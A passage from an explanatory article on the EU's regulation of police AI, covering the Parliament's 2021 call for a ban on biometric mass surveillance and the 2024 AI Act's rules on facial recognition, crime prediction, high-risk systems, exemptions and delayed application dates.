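The moratorium would temporarily stop detectives from comparing a photo of a robber with a database of police mugshots, but the ban would not apply because they would not be scanning the public. If they scanned the face of everyone entering a railway station, the ban could apply too, and it would remain in place after the moratorium ended.

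Whether it applied would depend on what counts as mass surveillance, which the resolution does not define. Paragraph 6 states only that mass surveillance is by definition unnecessary and disproportionate. A police force that deletes non-matching faces immediately, as South Wales Police did, could argue that its system is necessary and proportionate.

The call for a moratorium went further than the Parliament's position in January 2021, when it only asked the Commission to assess one, according to Wahl's *EP Input on AI*. MEPs also voted to express "strong concern" about iBorderCtrl, but the press release, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*, said they wanted to discontinue the project, which had ended two years earlier.

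### The case against the ban

The main opposition came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group at the time. On 5 October 2021 MEPs rejected amendments by some EPP members that would have removed the call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, as Mangin reported in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. All but seven EPP members then voted against the resolution, according to Rogal.

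The EPP agreed that AI must not violate fundamental rights. But its Belgian member Tom Vandenkendelaere argued that it was too easy to demand bans without considering the reality of police work, and that the Parliament needed to find a balance. Vitanov replied that some uses of AI were incompatible with fundamental rights, so the law had to prohibit them.

The disagreement was therefore about whether safeguards could ever make these uses acceptable. The British ruling in the Bridges case, which called for better safeguards, was closer to the EPP's view. Supporters of the ban could answer that safeguards do little for people who stay away from a demonstration because they fear the cameras.

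Johansson also leaned towards the EPP's position. She told MEPs that they did not have to choose between fundamental rights and public safety. She credited digital technology with helping police quickly catch the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries in July 2021. That case is an argument against the ban only if the police relied on biometric mass surveillance.

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost six months before the vote. The resolution could not change that proposal by itself, but EDRi thought it could influence the negotiations, according to Computer Weekly.

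## How do the AI Act's police rules compare with what the study advised?

The AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for live facial recognition, as González Fuster had suggested. It also bans some forms of crime prediction and the mass collection of face images from the internet, two practices that had worried her. She had also warned against general AI laws that exempt the police, but the Act exempts national security, keeps police systems out of the public register and gives large border databases extra time to comply.

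The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies directly in every member state, although Denmark and, in part, Ireland have opt-outs from some of its police rules. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly issued. Because the Act is binding, it largely answers González Fuster's worry that ethics might replace legal duties.

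### From the proposal to the final Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nine months after the study came out. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December 2023, and the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

The Act bans some AI systems and classes others as "high-risk". High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that supply them and the authorities that use them must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Much of the negotiation over policing was about which tools to ban and which to class as high-risk.

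| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Ban with exceptions, including for suspects in 32 types of crime | Full ban | Ban with exceptions, including for suspects in 16 types of crime |
| Facial recognition on recordings | High-risk | Ban, except for serious crimes and with a court's permission | High-risk, usually with authorisation |
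| Predicting who will offend | High-risk | Ban | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Untargeted scraping of face images | No specific rule | Ban | Ban |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Not required | Required | Required for public bodies |
| Register entries for police systems | Public | Public | Not public |
| National security | No express exemption | No express exemption | Exempt |

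The Parliament gave up its full ban on live facial recognition in the final negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. It did secure the impact assessments it had demanded in 2021, and a narrower ban on crime prediction than it had demanded that year. The exemption for national security and the exemption from the public register came from the governments, and both were in the Council's 2022 position. The Council said it made its changes for the police because operational data must be kept confidential.

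### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5 bans AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of what the Act bans. The police may not predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. They probably also may not rate a child as a future offender because a brother or friend has a high score. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

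A judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may, however, consult a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment. The Commission reasons that the tool supports a human decision based on the facts of the case. A system like COMPAS could therefore remain legal in Europe, classed as high-risk. González Fuster's objection to judging people by what similar people have done would still apply to it.

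The word "solely" creates a loophole like the one in the LED's rule on automated decisions. A police force could add one more fact to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. The Commission tries to prevent this by requiring any additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", but a court may have to decide which elements meet that standard.

The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so the police may use software that predicts which neighbourhoods will have burglaries and send more patrols there. If the software then counts a person's address in a high-crime area against him, the Commission treats the result as a prediction about that person, and the ban may apply. That reading does not help residents of "hotspots" who face more police checks because of the forecast alone.

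### An example: live facial recognition at a railway station

Suppose the police are looking for a man suspected of armed robbery. An informant tells them he will take a train from the city's main station on Friday morning. They have his photo and want to compare it with the faces of people entering the station.

1. **National law.** The country must have a law that allows this use. Without one, live facial recognition by the police in public places has been illegal since 2 February 2025. A country may adopt stricter rules than the Act or allow no exceptions at all.
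2. **The offence.** Armed robbery is on the Act's list of 16 types of crime, which also includes terrorism, murder, rape and drug trafficking. The national law must also cover it, and the maximum sentence must be at least four years. Burglary is not on the list, so the police could not use the system to find a burglar, even if they knew where he would be. Separate exceptions cover missing people, victims of certain crimes, and serious threats such as a terrorist attack.
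3. **The target.** The police must be looking for a specific person and have reason to expect him there. They may not scan the station in the hope of finding anyone who happens to be wanted.
4. **Impact assessment.** Before first using the system, the police must assess its effects on the suspect, the people in the reference database and the passengers. They must also consider less intrusive alternatives, such as posting officers who know what he looks like.
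5. **Registration.** They must enter the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public. In an emergency they can do this afterwards, but without undue delay.
6. **Authorisation.** A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve this particular use and limit its place, duration and target. A prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough, in the Commission's view. The police can install the cameras without this approval, but they need it each time they use them for live identification.
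7. **Urgency.** If the informant calls ten minutes before the train leaves, the police may start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
8. **The match.** Officers may not arrest the man solely because the software recognised him. Normally at least two trained people must check the match separately, unless a law considers this disproportionate.
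9. **Reporting.** The police must notify two supervisors, the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. They may be the same body. The supervisors report to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes combined figures without sensitive operational details.

These rules settle questions that González Fuster had left open, such as which crimes justify scanning a crowd and who must give permission. They are also stricter than the British approach. The European Commission describes a police van outside a football stadium that scans for vulnerable people, people of interest for intelligence purposes, and suspects in crimes ranging from burglary to serious offences. The Commission considers this illegal because the watchlist is too general and has no link to the match. South Wales Police had used a very similar watchlist.

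But the rule about targets limits only whom the police may look for. At a busy station the system would still scan thousands of passengers to find one man, and the Act does not require the police to get the passengers' consent. The ban also does not cover private companies acting for themselves. A shopping centre may look for known shoplifters without breaking the ban, although it would still have to comply with the GDPR. If the police asked it to run the same search for them, the ban would apply.

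### Recordings and face databases

If the man has already left the station, the police can search the recorded footage instead. Article 26(10) sets looser conditions for these searches. It does not limit them to the 16 types of crime, and the police may request authorisation up to 48 hours after starting. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exception could cover many ordinary searches, such as comparing a robber's image from a shop camera with police photos. The police may not run searches without any link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

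The difference matters for protesters. In another of the Commission's examples, the police search street recordings to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the authorities. The AI Act does not ban this, but the Commission doubts that it would be "strictly necessary", as the LED requires. It cites *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester was disproportionate.

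A similar dispute arose in Hungary, where parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let the police identify participants with facial recognition. Rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police compare the images. The Act treats identification after a short delay as live, so that police can't avoid the stricter rules for live identification by waiting a few minutes.

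Article 5 also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, the method Clearview AI used. In 2021, the Parliament had asked for a different ban, on police use of private face databases. The Act does not expressly cover police searches of existing databases, so data protection law may still be the main obstacle to them.

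### The high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including most of the tools in González Fuster's study:

- **Policing:** estimating the risk that someone will offend or become a victim, profiling people during investigations, judging the reliability of evidence, and lie detectors.
- **Borders:** assessing whether a traveller poses a security, health or illegal immigration risk, helping to decide asylum and visa applications, and lie detectors.
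- **Courts:** helping judges to research and interpret facts and law.

The iBorderCtrl lie detector would be legal if it met the AI Act's requirements. The Act does little to make EU-funded research more open, because it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

Annex III does not list software that only forecasts where crime will happen. The Act may also not cover simple scoring methods, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, which González Fuster had counted as AI. A points score like the one in London's Gangs Matrix might therefore face none of the Act's requirements, although it can harm people as much as a neural network can.

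For most tools on the list, the supplier checks its own compliance. Public bodies that use them must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the supervisor. The Parliament had wanted such assessments to be public where possible, but Article 27 does not require publication.

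The Act leaves the LED in place, so the weaknesses that González Fuster found there mostly remain. Article 86 does help by adding a right to ask for an explanation when an authority has used a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects someone. The right applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so it could help a driver whom an officer stopped after reading a computer's ranking.

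But national law can restrict this right, and the driver may never find out about the ranking. The Act normally requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but for law enforcement it applies the LED's weaker rules on information instead.

### The exemptions

The Act does not apply to AI systems that authorities use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Governments can cite the EU treaties in support of this exemption, since the treaties leave national security to each member state. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, regardless of which agency carries it out. Police who search a station for a terrorist as part of a criminal investigation must follow the steps above. If an intelligence service scans the same station to protect national security, the Act does not apply, but national law and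 the European Convention on Human Rights still do. The boundary is hardest to draw in counter-terrorism, where police and intelligence services often work on the same cases.

Police, migration and border authorities also register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and the responsible supervisors can see. Under Article 49(4), even these entries omit the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment. The argument for secrecy is that disclosure could endanger investigations or help criminals avoid detection.

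This is a good reason to hide where cameras will be on a given day, but a weaker one for hiding that a police force owns the system. The Council of Europe's approach, a public assessment with a confidential appendix, would have been better. Under the AI Act, supervisors can still demand the full documents, but journalists, researchers and defence lawyers have no public list to start from.

The third exemption concerns the EU's large databases for borders and security, including the travel authorisation system ETIAS. AI components that come into use before 2 August 2027 need not comply until 31 December 2030. According to the Act, transition periods are needed to allow time to adapt and to keep systems running. The final version is stricter than the Commission's proposal, which would have exempted existing components indefinitely unless someone changed them significantly. The exemption may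 matter less for ETIAS than it seems, because the system's written risk indicators might not count as AI under the Act.

EDRi and other rights groups objected in 2024 that the Act gave police, migration and security authorities separate, weaker rules. The criticism is fair for the register and for the information given to individuals. It is less convincing for live facial recognition, which the Act restricts more tightly for police than for private companies.

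### When the rules apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law came from the same package as the proposed changes to the GDPR. The dates for police and border systems are now:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on crime prediction, face scraping and live facial recognition | 2 February 2025 |
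| Penalties for breaking the bans | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties, including impact assessments and the rules on searching recordings | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems, if their design stays the same | 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of large EU databases that come into use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The Omnibus also sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but this does not concern typical police software. Despite the delay, police must still carry out an impact assessment before using live facial recognition, because Article 5 itself requires one. The Commission had already told police in its guidelines to do this without waiting for the high-risk rules to apply.

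The European Union justified the postponement by saying that technical standards were late and that national supervisory authorities were slow to be set up. The delay also gives suppliers more time to qualify for the exemption for older systems. If a supplier sells the first copy of a risk-scoring program in November 2027, other police forces can buy the same model later and use it without meeting the high-risk requirements until August 2030, as long as its design does not change significantly. Before the Omnibus, the supplier would have had to sell that first copy before August 2026.

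The Omnibus also lets authorities reuse parts of their data protection assessments in their impact assessments. This saves work, but it could encourage police to concentrate on privacy and neglect other effects, such as those on demonstrations. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, although they can still ask the police directly where other laws give them that power.

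National authorities will remain responsible for enforcement against the police. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some AI systems, but not those used for law enforcement, border management or justice, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The European Commission says that people can also rely on the bans directly in national courts and ask a judge to stop an illegal use.
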